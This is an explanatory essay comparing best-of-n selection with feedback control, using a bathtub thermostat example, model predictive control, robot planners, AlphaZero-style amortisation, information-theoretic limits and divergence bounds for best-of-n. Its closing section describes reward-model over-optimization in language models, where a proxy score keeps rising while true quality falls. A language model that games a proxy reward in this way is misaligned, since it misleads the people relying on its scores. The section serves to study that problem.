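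Best-of-n is a wasteful way to search when only a few trials are possible. Suppose a baker has ten test loaves to find the best oven temperature. Loaves baked at 180, 200 and 240°C score 5, 7 and 4. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to these results to predict the score at every untested temperature, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks a temperature where a very good score still seems plausible, such as 215°C. If that loaf scores 8, later trials will probably stay nearby, and if it scores 3, they will move away.

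The baker is selecting, since the aim is to keep the best of ten temperatures. But choosing each new temperature is a control problem within that search, of the kind Demski described, because the choice depends on the results so far and a wasted loaf can't be recovered. A program can even plan several trials ahead, choosing the experiment that will make later ones most informative. Demski thought this was rarely worthwhile, because the planning usually takes more computation than it saves. Simple methods such as gradient descent have instead succeeded by taking very many steps with little computation for each.

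Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Solver at the Right Time*, measured how much feedback adds to a computation of this kind. Their programs looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies in which neither player of a game could gain by changing strategy alone. There are several standard methods, or solvers, for improving a pair of strategies step by step, but one that starts well may later begin to cycle. In one game, switching solvers after 20 evaluations of the payoffs reduced the average error over the run by 69%.

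The researchers trained three kinds of program to choose among seven solvers. The first received only the game and picked one solver for the whole run. The second also received how many of its 200 evaluations it had used, so it could change solvers on a schedule. The third also received feedback on the run, including whether the strategies were still moving or had begun to oscillate, and could change solvers every ten evaluations. The researchers tested the programs on 512 new games of each size. The table shows how much the feedback-driven program reduced average error relative to each of the other two.

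| Compared with | 3 actions per player | 4 actions per player | 5 actions per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solver for the whole run | 11.7% | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| Changing solvers on a schedule | 4.5% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

The scheduled program uses no feedback once the run has begun, so the second row better measures what feedback contributes. For the smallest games the benefit may be zero, since the 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 9.0%. The benefit was two to three times larger than average on the hardest 5% of games. Most of the possible improvement came from picking the right solver at the start, and one well-timed change provided most of the rest. The budget excludes the computation that the choosing program uses, the overhead Demski worried about. Sun and colleagues report that when the payoffs are quick to look up, the benefit outweighs this overhead only in some settings.

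Most of these solvers revise one pair of strategies rather than compare a population of candidates, so the experiment is about steering a computation in general. The result should also matter for selection when early trials help show which later ones are worth making. The baker has such information after three loaves, but steering wouldn't help the thief guessing the code of a stolen bank card, because wrong guesses don't show which of the remaining codes to try next.

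### Same behaviour, same mechanism, same explanation

People who say that control reduces to search, or search to control, may mean that the two behave alike, work alike, or succeed for the same reason. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Two systems can behave alike even if only one of them searches. A second tub controller could try a million values of $u$ in a model every ten minutes and apply the one that scores best. Its water would follow the same temperatures as water under the multiplication rule, to within rounding, but only while conditions stayed the same. If the water is 10 degrees too cold and must be within 3 degrees of the target when guests arrive in ten minutes, the searching controller can discard every action that breaks this limit and add 7 degrees, while the multiplication rule still adds 6.2.

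Zanon and Bemporad developed their method for engineers who have a well-tuned linear rule but need to respect limits. They can replace the rule with a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. If its cost function is chosen to match the rule, the new controller acts like the old one until a limit constrains it. How it acts after that depends partly on which of the infinitely many matching cost functions the engineer chose. So an observer couldn't tell, even from a perfect match in ordinary conditions, what the system will do at its limits.

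To show that two systems work alike, we have to look at how they arrive at their actions. By this standard, gradient descent on a quadratic and a proportional controller are the same, since both repeat the same update, though one updates a parameter and the other a temperature. The multiplication rule and the million-option search work differently. Neither search nor control is always a form of the other, because the multiplication rule controls without comparing candidates and best-of-n searches without correcting anything.

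To explain why a device works, we need to know how its settings were chosen as well as how it operates. The number 0.618 could have come from the algebra above or from an engineer who tried various settings and kept the best. The commenter who preferred formulas admitted that he had used trial and error the day before, on a device that kept overshooting. He changed its settings until the overshooting stopped, which took two minutes, while the mathematics would have been tedious. As with the thermostat, selection explains the settings, and the feedback loop explains why the device then stops in the right place.

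The solver-switching program has a similar history. Sun and colleagues first trained it to imitate a procedure that scored candidate solvers by how well the rest of the run went, and its average error was 10 to 12% higher without this stage. Part of its skill therefore comes from that procedure's comparison of candidates, but on a new game it chooses solvers without trying the ones it rejects.

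## Controllers that search before each action

The tub controller that tries a million actions in a model before each step both selects and controls. Engineers have used controllers like this for decades, usually to search over whole trajectories rather than single actions.

### Two routes to the best trajectory

Optimal control assigns a cost to every possible trajectory and looks for the lowest. Suppose the tub's heater and cold tap can change the temperature by at most 1 degree every ten minutes, and we plan two steps ahead. As before, $x$ is the temperature minus the target and $u$ is the change we make, so the next state is $x+u$. We want to minimise

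$$x_0^2+u_0^2+x_1^2+u_1^2+x_2^2$$

Apart from the tub, this example comes from the textbook on model predictive control by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl.

Bellman's dynamic programming works backward from the last step. Ignoring the 1-degree limit, the cost with one step left is $x^2+u^2+(x+u)^2$, which is lowest at $u=-x/2$, where it equals $1.5x^2$. With two steps left, the cost is therefore $x^2+u^2+1.5(x+u)^2$, which is lowest at $u=-0.6x$. With three steps left the fraction is 0.615, and with more it approaches the 0.618 of the tub's multiplication rule. The result is a policy, because it gives the best action for every temperature. But a program that can't use algebra has to work through every state, and six quantities with 100 possible values each make a trillion states.

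The Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues took another route in the 1950s. They found conditions that the best trajectory from one given starting point has to meet. The conditions attach a price $p_t$ to each state, which is the amount by which the remaining cost would rise if that state were slightly higher. In this example they are

$$p_2=2x_2,\qquad p_1=2x_1+p_2,\qquad u_t=-\tfrac12\,p_{t+1}$$

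The states follow from the starting point and the costates follow from the end, so we have to solve for both together. If the tub is 1 degree too cold, the solution is an open-loop plan to add 0.6 degrees and then 0.2. If rain leaves the water 1 degree too cold after the first step, the plan still adds 0.2 degrees, while Bellman's policy adds 0.5.

### Measure, plan, act, repeat

Model predictive control makes a plan for one starting point and replaces it after each action. The controller measures the state, finds the best sequence of actions over a limited horizon, and applies only the first action. It then moves the horizon one step forward and repeats the procedure, which is why Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, also call it receding horizon control.

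When the tub is 1 degree too cold, this controller adds 0.6 degrees and discards the rest of its plan. If the rain comes, it measures an error of 1 degree and adds 0.6 again. Rawlings and his co-authors point out that the controller implements a policy without computing all of it, because it works out the best action only for the states the tub reaches.

The search lets the controller plan around limits on its actions. If the tub is 3 degrees too hot, the best plan without limits is to remove 1.8 degrees and then 0.6. Cutting each action to a 1-degree limit would give 1 and then 0.6. The planner finds 1 and then 1, because it accounts for the limit on the first action when choosing the second. The search can also use information about the future. If we know that someone will add cold water in twenty minutes, a planner can warm the tub beforehand, whereas the multiplication rule does nothing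 until the temperature drops.

The feedback corrects for errors in the model. Suppose the heater delivers only 80% of what the model predicts. The open-loop plan leaves the tub 0.36 degrees too cold. The replanning controller roughly halves the error at every step, so after five steps the error is less than 0.04 degrees.

Replanning doesn't correct every error. If the tub loses 0.3 degrees every ten minutes and the model omits this, the water settles half a degree too cold. At that temperature, the planner adds 0.3 degrees each time, which only replaces the loss. Hauswirth and colleagues observe that model predictive control gets robustness from feedback but still relies on an accurate model. Each plan also assumes that no later correction will be needed. Rawlings and colleagues show that this makes no difference when the future is certain, but under uncertainty the planner's action can differ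 from that of the best policy. An unexpected disturbance may also leave the system in a state from which no plan satisfies the limits, and then the controller needs some other rule.

### Random plans in a learned model

Many robots have no convenient equations to solve, so their planners generate candidates at random. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a small planner of this kind in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*. In their simulation, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a goal position. The planner uses a world model, a learned model that predicts the effects of actions. This one consists of three neural networks whose predictions the planner averages.

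The planner begins with 32 sequences of six actions. Up to eight come from simple ideas, such as pushing straight toward the goal, circling the block or continuing the previous plan. Most of the others are random variations on the straight push or the previous plan. The model predicts the result of each sequence, and the planner scores it mainly by how close the block gets to the goal's position and angle. It then draws another 32 sequences resembling the best five, a refinement called the cross-entropy method. The pusher carries out the first action of the best sequence and the procedure repeats, so each cycle of the control loop includes a selection from 64 candidates.

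The pusher completed 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it made a new plan at every step, but only 16.8 when it carried out four actions between plans. Much of the difference seems to come from the additional search rather than from feedback. When the planner ran eight rounds of search every four steps instead of two rounds at every step, which takes the same computation, it completed 34.2 tasks. A planner with perfect predictions, which gains no information from measurements, also lost about as many tasks as the learned one when it replanned less often. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues hadn't planned the eight-round comparison in advance, and using the extra computation for more candidates per round didn't close the gap.

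Other planners search much more and take far fewer measurements. The planner in *AnyGoal* (2026) scores 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per plan, then carries out all 25 actions in the plan before measuring again. Episodes last at most 50 actions, so it makes at most two plans in each.

### Short horizons, wrong models and slow planning

A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can miss the value of preparation. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal position to reach an object, which at first makes the situation look worse. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planners on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. One planner looked five steps ahead and ranked actions by how close they would bring the arm and objects to a target. Even when it used the simulator itself as its model, so that all its predictions were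 correct, its success rate fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty.

They also gave planners a learned model and an image of the completed task. An expert took between 16 and 53 steps to complete the task. The table shows how often the planners succeeded.

| Steps planned ahead | Without measuring after the start | Measuring after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
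| 30 | 36% | 52% |

Feedback added 7 percentage points with the short horizon and 16 with the long one. It corrects the planner's estimate of where the arm is, but it can't show which nearby position leads to a distant goal. The long horizon took six times as much computation as the short one, but it still reached 47% when limited to the same amount. The five-step planner's success rate rose to 76% when it received intermediate goals five steps ahead, taken from an expert's run of the same task.

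An expert's run usually isn't available, so *PILOT* (Liu, Cui and Desingh, 2026) used a video model to generate the intermediate goals from a written instruction. The method was tested on a real robot arm that had to pick up objects and place them in containers. The planner failed in all 80 trials when it planned straight toward a photograph of the completed task. With the generated intermediate goals, it succeeded in 55% of trials.

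Learned models cause a different problem when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on a table where the block stopped almost as soon as the pusher did. When they let the block slide somewhat further, successes fell from 33.7 of 64 to between 4 and 23, depending on how slippery the table was. A planner with exact predictions still completed 44 to 56, so most of the loss came from the learned model.

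More search can make a model's errors matter more, because a plan can score well when the model is wrong about it. *Back on Track* (2026) explains that implausible actions take a model beyond its training data, where the search can exploit its errors. Its system samples plans near the actions that a trained policy proposes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) found a case in which additional search may have done harm. In one scene of the block-pushing task, a planner that improved its plan four times reached a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded. With twelve improvements, the predicted cost was lower, at 10.3, but the task failed. The amount of search affected success in only one of eight scenes, and Chen couldn't say whether errors in the model were responsible.

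A planner also has to finish before the situation changes. Zhang and colleagues' planner takes about 19 milliseconds on a laptop, well within the 100 milliseconds between actions. Chen avoided the problem by pausing the simulated physics during planning, which isn't possible with a real robot.

An agent can save time by learning when to stop searching. In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to steer a spaceship past several planets by firing its thrusters once. In the hardest scenes, an agent that acted immediately had an average loss of 0.583, while one that first tested and revised its choice in an exact simulator had an average loss of 0.068. Another network learned to decide after each trial whether to continue, and it used fewer trials in easier scenes. This network is a trained policy that handles the control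 problem Demski described within search.

### Computing the answers in advance

If the same situations keep coming up, an engineer can do the searching before the controller starts work. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002), in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, developed an algorithm that does this for linear systems with limits and quadratic costs. For the tub, the planner's first action turns out to be

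$$u=\begin{cases}1 & x\le -\tfrac53\\[2pt] -\tfrac35x & -\tfrac53\le x\le \tfrac53\\[2pt] -1 & x\ge \tfrac53\end{cases}$$

When the tub is less than 1.67 degrees from the target, the controller corrects 60% of the error. Otherwise, it heats or cools as much as it can. It takes exactly the same actions as the planner with the two-step horizon, but without planning.

The answer comes in straight pieces because each piece corresponds to one set of actions at their limits, and the other actions then follow from linear equations. The slope depends on the cost function. In the exercise sheet *Optimal Control* (2023), the cost function leaves out the final temperature, so the second action does nothing to reduce the cost and the planner in effect looks one step ahead instead of two. With equal weights on error and effort, the middle piece therefore corrects only half the error.

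The resulting controller can run on very simple hardware. *Embedded Model Predictive Controller on Low-Cost Low-End Microcontroller for Electrical Drives* (2021) describes storing the pieces in lookup tables, so the chip can find the right one using only addition and multiplication. The paper calls this step a search, but the chip compares the measured state with the boundaries between pieces rather than comparing possible actions.

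Large problems can have too many pieces to compute or store. Each action in the tub's plan can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a two-step plan has nine combinations, of which five actually occur. A twenty-step plan has about 3.5 billion combinations, though many never occur. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proposes using a neural network as a compact substitute for the table.

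For the tub, a tiny network is enough:

$$u=1-\max\!\left(0,\tfrac35x+1\right)+\max\!\left(0,\tfrac35x-1\right)$$

Each $\max$ is a standard unit in neural networks, so two units reproduce the planner's actions exactly. *YANNs* (2025) presents networks that exactly represent larger piecewise linear functions.

A precomputed table or network is correct only for the model, objective and limits used to compute it. If the cold tap breaks, changing one limit in a planner is enough for every later plan to account for it. The table or network still selects cold water when the tub is too hot, until someone recomputes it.

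### Training a network to replace the search

Nobody can tabulate the best move for every chess position, but a network can learn from a search and generalise to positions it hasn't encountered. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go, learns in this way. For each position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. These outputs guide a tree search through possible lines of play, and the search returns more often to moves that look good.

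Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20%, but the search spends 480 of its 800 simulated lines on that move. Training then shifts the network's 20% toward 60%, and its estimate of the winner toward the actual result of the game. The improved network guides the next search, which provides better training examples. After many games the network can choose strong moves without searching, but AlphaZero still searches during play because this makes it stronger. Its successor MuZero also learns the model it searches with, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes.

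The AI researcher Beren Millidge used the terms direct and amortised optimization for the two ways of reaching an answer. A direct optimizer works out the best action for the situation it is in. If $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in situation $s$, it computes

$$a^*=\arg\min_a C(s,a)$$

An amortised optimizer uses a function $f_\phi$, such as a neural network with parameters $\phi$, that training has already fitted to $N$ examples of situations $s_i$ and good answers $a_i$:

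$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\!\left(f_\phi(s_i),a_i\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the example. In a new situation the system outputs $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. It is called "amortised" because training spreads the computation over all later uses. Trial-and-error learning can also produce an amortised optimizer, even if nobody supplies good answers. For example, *LaLa-World* (2026) contrasts PlaNet, which searches for actions in a world model while it operates, with Dreamer, which trains a policy on imagined experience in such a model.

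Amortisation can save a lot of time. In Chen's comparison on 16 block-pushing scenes, a sampling planner solved 2 with 49 seconds of computation. LePlanner, a trained network that produces a plan and refines it in three steps, solved all 16 in under 6 seconds. The comparison probably overstates LePlanner's advantage, because the sampling planner was allowed less search than in the world model's original publication, and Chen couldn't rule out that LePlanner had been trained on the test scenes.

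Many systems combine the two methods. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's argument, treats them as ends of a spectrum and gives AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as an example of a hybrid. In Liu and colleagues' robot, starting the planner from actions suggested by a trained policy raised success from 55% to 68.8%, although the policy alone succeeded in only 13.8% of trials. Alrasheed and colleagues applied best-of-n by generating eight action sequences with a policy and using a world model to pick the one with the best predicted outcome. With intermediate goals taken from an expert's run, this raised success from 65% to 77%. On tasks with new objects or movements, both the policy and the combination almost always failed, because the world model could only choose among the policy's proposals.

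According to the summary of Millidge's argument, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, whereas an amortised one depends on how its learned function generalises. This contrast is weaker for a planner that searches in a learned model. Such a planner is a direct optimizer, but its predictions come from a network that generalises from examples, and on the slippery table the planner failed when the network did.

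Some commenters also questioned how sharply the two kinds of system differ inside. One pointed out that a system could learn a standard direct optimization algorithm from data. A feed-forward network, which passes its input once through a fixed series of layers, might therefore be a direct optimizer too. For example, if a tub has only the settings −1, 0 and 1, early layers can calculate the cost of all three, and later layers can output the setting with the lowest cost. The fixed number of layers limits how many reasoning steps the network can take in sequence, and Millidge thought this would make powerful search within a single pass difficult. But a shallow comparison of candidates needs no loop, so a network whose answers were produced in advance by training may still compare candidates when it runs.

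## Comparing the strength of best-of-n selection and feedback

Best-of-n gets stronger as it draws more candidates, while a feedback controller gets stronger as it gets more information about the current state. Researchers have proved limits on how much each can gain, and we can also give both the same task and calculate how often each succeeds.

### What best-of-n gains from more candidates

The win rate of best-of-n is the chance that the highest-scoring of a language model's $n$ replies beats one fresh reply from the same model. To find it, put the fresh reply together with the $n$ candidates. All $n+1$ replies come from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh reply comes out on top once in $n+1$ times, and best-of-n therefore wins with probability

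$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The win rate is 90% with nine candidates and 99% with 99. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it can't be higher. It is lower when replies can tie.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much selection has changed the model's behaviour, which the win rate doesn't show. To calculate it, we divide each reply's probability under best-of-n by its probability under the original model and take the logarithm. We then average this over the replies that best-of-n returns. If we use natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

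To calculate the divergence, give each reply a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the model's replies that score lower. A single reply is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ candidates do, which happens with probability $u^n$, so its rank has the density $nu^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of that density is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

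This calculation treats rank as continuous, as if the model never gave the same reply twice. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and the scorer prefers "yes", selection can at most make it always answer "yes", a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten candidates, and more as candidates are added. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which several papers had used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. They also showed that it exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely reply. If no reply is more likely than one in a billion, as is plausible for long texts, the error for 1,000 candidates is at most 0.002 nats.

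| Candidates | Highest possible win rate | Upper bound on divergence (nats) | Average best score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 8.21 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 12.82 | 4.86 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The best of 1,000 candidates then scores 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, and another 999,000 candidates add only 1.62. For large $n$, the average best score grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. It would grow faster if extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution. If scores have a maximum, as when answers are marked right or wrong, it stops growing once the best candidate almost always reaches that maximum.

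Growth is similarly slow for any method that changes the probabilities of replies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if scores are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the divergence is at most $K$ nats, the average score can't rise by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats, where the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and it gets 3.24. Doing much better is hard because excellent replies are rare, and a model has to change a great deal to produce them reliably.

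### What feedback gains from information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a system's state. If the state $x$ has probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a tub that is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures has 3 bits. A controller that reliably brings the tub to one temperature removes all 3 bits. The tub's temperature must have low entropy for the controller to hit a narrow target, but that isn't enough for good control, since the tub could reliably be at the wrong temperature.

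Two papers by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd limit how much entropy feedback can remove. They stated the result in a short letter and gave a fuller proof in 2004. Let $X$ be the state before the controller acts and $C$ the action it takes. The mutual information $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces our uncertainty about the state. As Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, proved,

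$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}}\ \le\ \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes in one step. The first term on the right is the most that any action taken without measuring could remove. Each bit of information therefore lets feedback remove at most one extra bit of entropy, which is why *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* calls feedback "essentially a zero sum game".

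Their simplest example works like a coin under a cup. The coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and we can either leave it or turn it over. If we don't look, one bit of entropy remains whatever we do. If we look and turn over only tails, the coin always ends up heads, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If we misread the coin one time in ten, the reading gives us 0.53 bits of information. The coin then ends up tails one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so we have again removed as much entropy as we gained in information, 0.53 bits.

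The proof takes four steps:

1. Sort the starting states into groups by the action that the controller takes. Within a group it treats every state alike, as a controller that doesn't measure would.
2. Within each group it can therefore remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$.
3. The average uncertainty within the groups was $H(X)-I(X;C)$ before the action, so at least $H(X)-I(X;C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ remains afterwards.
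4. Putting the groups back together can only add uncertainty about the final state.

The maximum in the inequality is taken over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, and the difference can be large. Suppose a dial has 32 positions and a button for each. The matching button resets the dial to zero, and any other button spins it to a random position. If the dial is equally likely to be at any of eight positions, pressing a button blindly raises the entropy from 3 bits to about 4.8. Someone who reads the dial first gains 3 bits of information and can press the matching button, which lowers the entropy to zero. The 3 bits of information therefore make the final entropy about 4.8 bits lower than blind pressing would from the same start. The inequality still holds because its maximum includes the case where the dial's position is already certain and a fixed button resets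 it every time, so the entropy stays at zero.

Suppose the tub's temperature error and the thermometer's error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 degrees and 1 degree. The reading then carries 1.16 bits of information about the temperature error, which is the most a controller can remove using that reading. A controller that corrects the whole measured error leaves a standard deviation of 1 degree and removes exactly 1 bit. One that corrects 80% leaves 0.89 degrees and removes the full 1.16 bits, because it allows for the thermometer's errors. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) works through the same kind of example and shows that here each bit of information can at best reduce the mean squared error to a quarter, which halves the typical error.

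Some systems can't be held in place without information. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow, for example by doubling at every step. Without measurement, uncertainty about the state then grows by one bit per step, so feedback needs at least one bit per step to prevent that growth. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic equation and switched on feedback at step 50. The feedback held the state close to a point it would otherwise have left, until they switched it off at step 150 and the irregular motion returned.

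The inequality is much less useful over many steps. Bania calls the many-step version "very weak" because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. It guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the limit, and other strategies may violate it.

### Keeping a tub within three degrees

Suppose that the weather changes the tub's temperature by a random amount every ten minutes. If $x$ is the error, $u$ the controller's correction and $w$ the weather, then

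$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$$

where each $w_t$ comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tub starts at the target temperature, and has to stay within 3 degrees of it for 100 steps.

With no controller, $u$ is always zero and the errors accumulate. We can calculate the chance of staying in the band by updating the probability distribution over temperatures at each step and discarding the part outside the band. After the first few steps, about 9% of the remaining probability is lost at each step. The chance of staying in the band is about 1 in 12,000 for 100 steps and about 6 in a billion for 200.

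With the rule $u=-x$, the controller cancels the whole error, so the next error comes only from new weather. That error is within 3 degrees 99.73% of the time, so the chance of lasting 100 steps is $0.9973^{100}$, or 76%. For 200 steps it is 58%.

Best-of-n can reach the same success rates by running many uncontrolled tubs and keeping one that has stayed in the band:

| Steps | One uncontrolled tub | One controlled tub | Uncontrolled tubs needed to match the controller |
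|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 12,000 | 76% | about 17,000 |
| 200 | 6 in a billion | 58% | about 150 million |

Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of candidates by about 9,000. The controller performs somewhat worse on the longer task, but it carries no error from one step to the next.

The candidates in this comparison are finished runs, and best-of-n works here only if we can use the tub from the best run. If we had to choose a fixed schedule of heating and cooling beforehand, more candidates wouldn't help. No schedule has a better chance than doing nothing, because the weather is equally likely to go either way. A schedule that did well in one run did so because of that run's weather, which won't repeat.

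The two methods also combine. With two controlled tubs, the chance that at least one lasts 100 steps is 94%.

### Copying the survivors

Selection works far better when it is applied after every step instead of only at the end. If we simulate 100 uncontrolled tubs and, after each step, replace those that have left the band with copies of those that haven't, about nine tubs need replacing each time. The chance that all 100 leave in the same step is negligible, so after 100 steps the simulation almost certainly contains tubs whose whole history lies within the band.

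Selection with copying takes 10,000 simulated steps for the 100-step task and 20,000 for the 200-step task, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the task, as it does for the controller. Best-of-n without copying takes many more steps. An uncontrolled tub leaves the band after about 13 steps on average, so even if we stop each failed run immediately, best-of-17,000 takes around 220,000 steps on the 100-step task. Matching the controller on the 200-step task takes about 2 billion steps.

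Copying recovers so much of the controller's advantage because it also uses the current state. After every step, the program checks which tubs are still in the band and continues only from those. This selection is a form of feedback because it keeps returning the population as a whole to the band, even though no single tub corrects anything.

Copying the surviving tubs doesn't make them more stable. Once the copying stops, a surviving tub drifts out of range after about 11 more steps on average, whereas a controlled tub keeps correcting its drift. Copying also requires a system that we can duplicate in its current state, such as a simulation or an unfinished text, but not a real tub.

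For text, the difference between selecting at the end and selecting along the way can be just as large. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) analyses a simplified model in which a text consists of independent parts and its score is the average of their scores. Suppose a text has 100 parts, each with a normally distributed score. Generating 1,000 whole texts and keeping the best improves the average part by 0.32 standard deviations. Drawing each part ten times and keeping the best draw improves it by 1.54 and takes a hundredth as much text. Good and bad parts mostly cancel out within a text, so whole texts vary little in score, and even the best of 1,000 contains many mediocre parts.

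The gain is smaller in practice because the parts of a real text depend on each other, as Verdun and colleagues acknowledge, and because a scorer may not give a high score to a good beginning. According to Beirami and colleagues, selecting block by block generally gives similar results to selecting whole replies while using about a tenth as many candidates.

### Why the two strengths have no common unit

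The estimate that the controller was equivalent to 17,000 candidates, or about 14 bits, depends on the baseline, as it did for the missile. By Yudkowsky's measure, a successful 100-step run counts as 13.5 bits of optimization when the baseline is an uncontrolled tub. A tub whose controller corrects only half of each error succeeds a little over 40% of the time, and against that baseline the same run counts as just over 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd use a third baseline, the best result that any action chosen without measurement could achieve from any starting distribution.

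The amount of information a controller receives also doesn't measure how often it succeeds. Suppose the tub's thermometer rounds the error to the nearest whole degree. The controller still succeeds 68% of the time. Its readings carry about 2.2 bits each, or more than 200 bits over the run, but the final temperature has only about 3.3 bits less entropy than it would without control. The controller uses most of this information to remove uncertainty that the weather keeps adding, and the final entropy doesn't reflect that. With a perfect thermometer, the information would be infinite and the inequality would set no limit, but the controller would still fail 24% of the time.

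The value of a bit also depends on what it gives access to. A thief with a stolen bank card needs 13.3 bits to know the code, whether the account holds $100 or $1 million. Bania proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, the advantage of feedback over the best open-loop plan is at most some function of the amount of information, and that this function is zero when there is no information. But the function differs from problem to problem, so it doesn't give a general way to convert bits into results.

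If we run only the controlled tub, the 17,000 uncontrolled tubs in the comparison are counterfactual, like the missile's alternative flights. We can calculate what they would have done because we wrote down the equation for the weather. We usually can't write such an equation for a controller in the real world.

Finally, we have to decide what counts as a trial. The controller made one run with 100 measurements, while best-of-n made 17,000 runs, most of which ended early. So many failures may be acceptable if a failed run only wastes computing time, but if each run is a flight with passengers, even the controller's 24% failure rate is far too high. Neither divergence nor entropy measures the harm done by failed runs.

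### When the score is a flawed proxy

So far the score has been exactly what we wanted. In practice it is often a proxy, such as a network's prediction of which replies people will prefer. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. When best-of-1,000 picks a reply with a proxy score 4.58 above average, its true quality is on average only 2.29 above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because a reply is more likely to come first if the scorer has overrated it. In general the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

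$$\frac{\text{variance of true quality}}{\text{variance of true quality}+\text{variance of the error}}$$

This shrinkage makes selection less useful but never harmful, since true quality still rises with more candidates. Rare, large errors can make true quality fall as candidates are added. Suppose a scorer is exact except for one reply in 10,000, which gets the top score although its quality is average. With 100 candidates, the chosen reply is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than usual, and with 1,000 it is 2.9 better. With 10,000 the gain falls to 1.4, because the candidates are now more likely than not to include a faulty reply. With 100,000 it is close to zero. This is over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls.

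*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this systematically in language models. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a network of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy networks on pairs of replies in which the large network had labeled the better one, then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

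With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

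At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had gained less and over-optimized less than best-of-n, but that doesn't make it safer. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, because a model can change in ways that have nothing to do with the score. For example, if training switched a model from American to British spelling, the divergence would grow while the quality stayed the same. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

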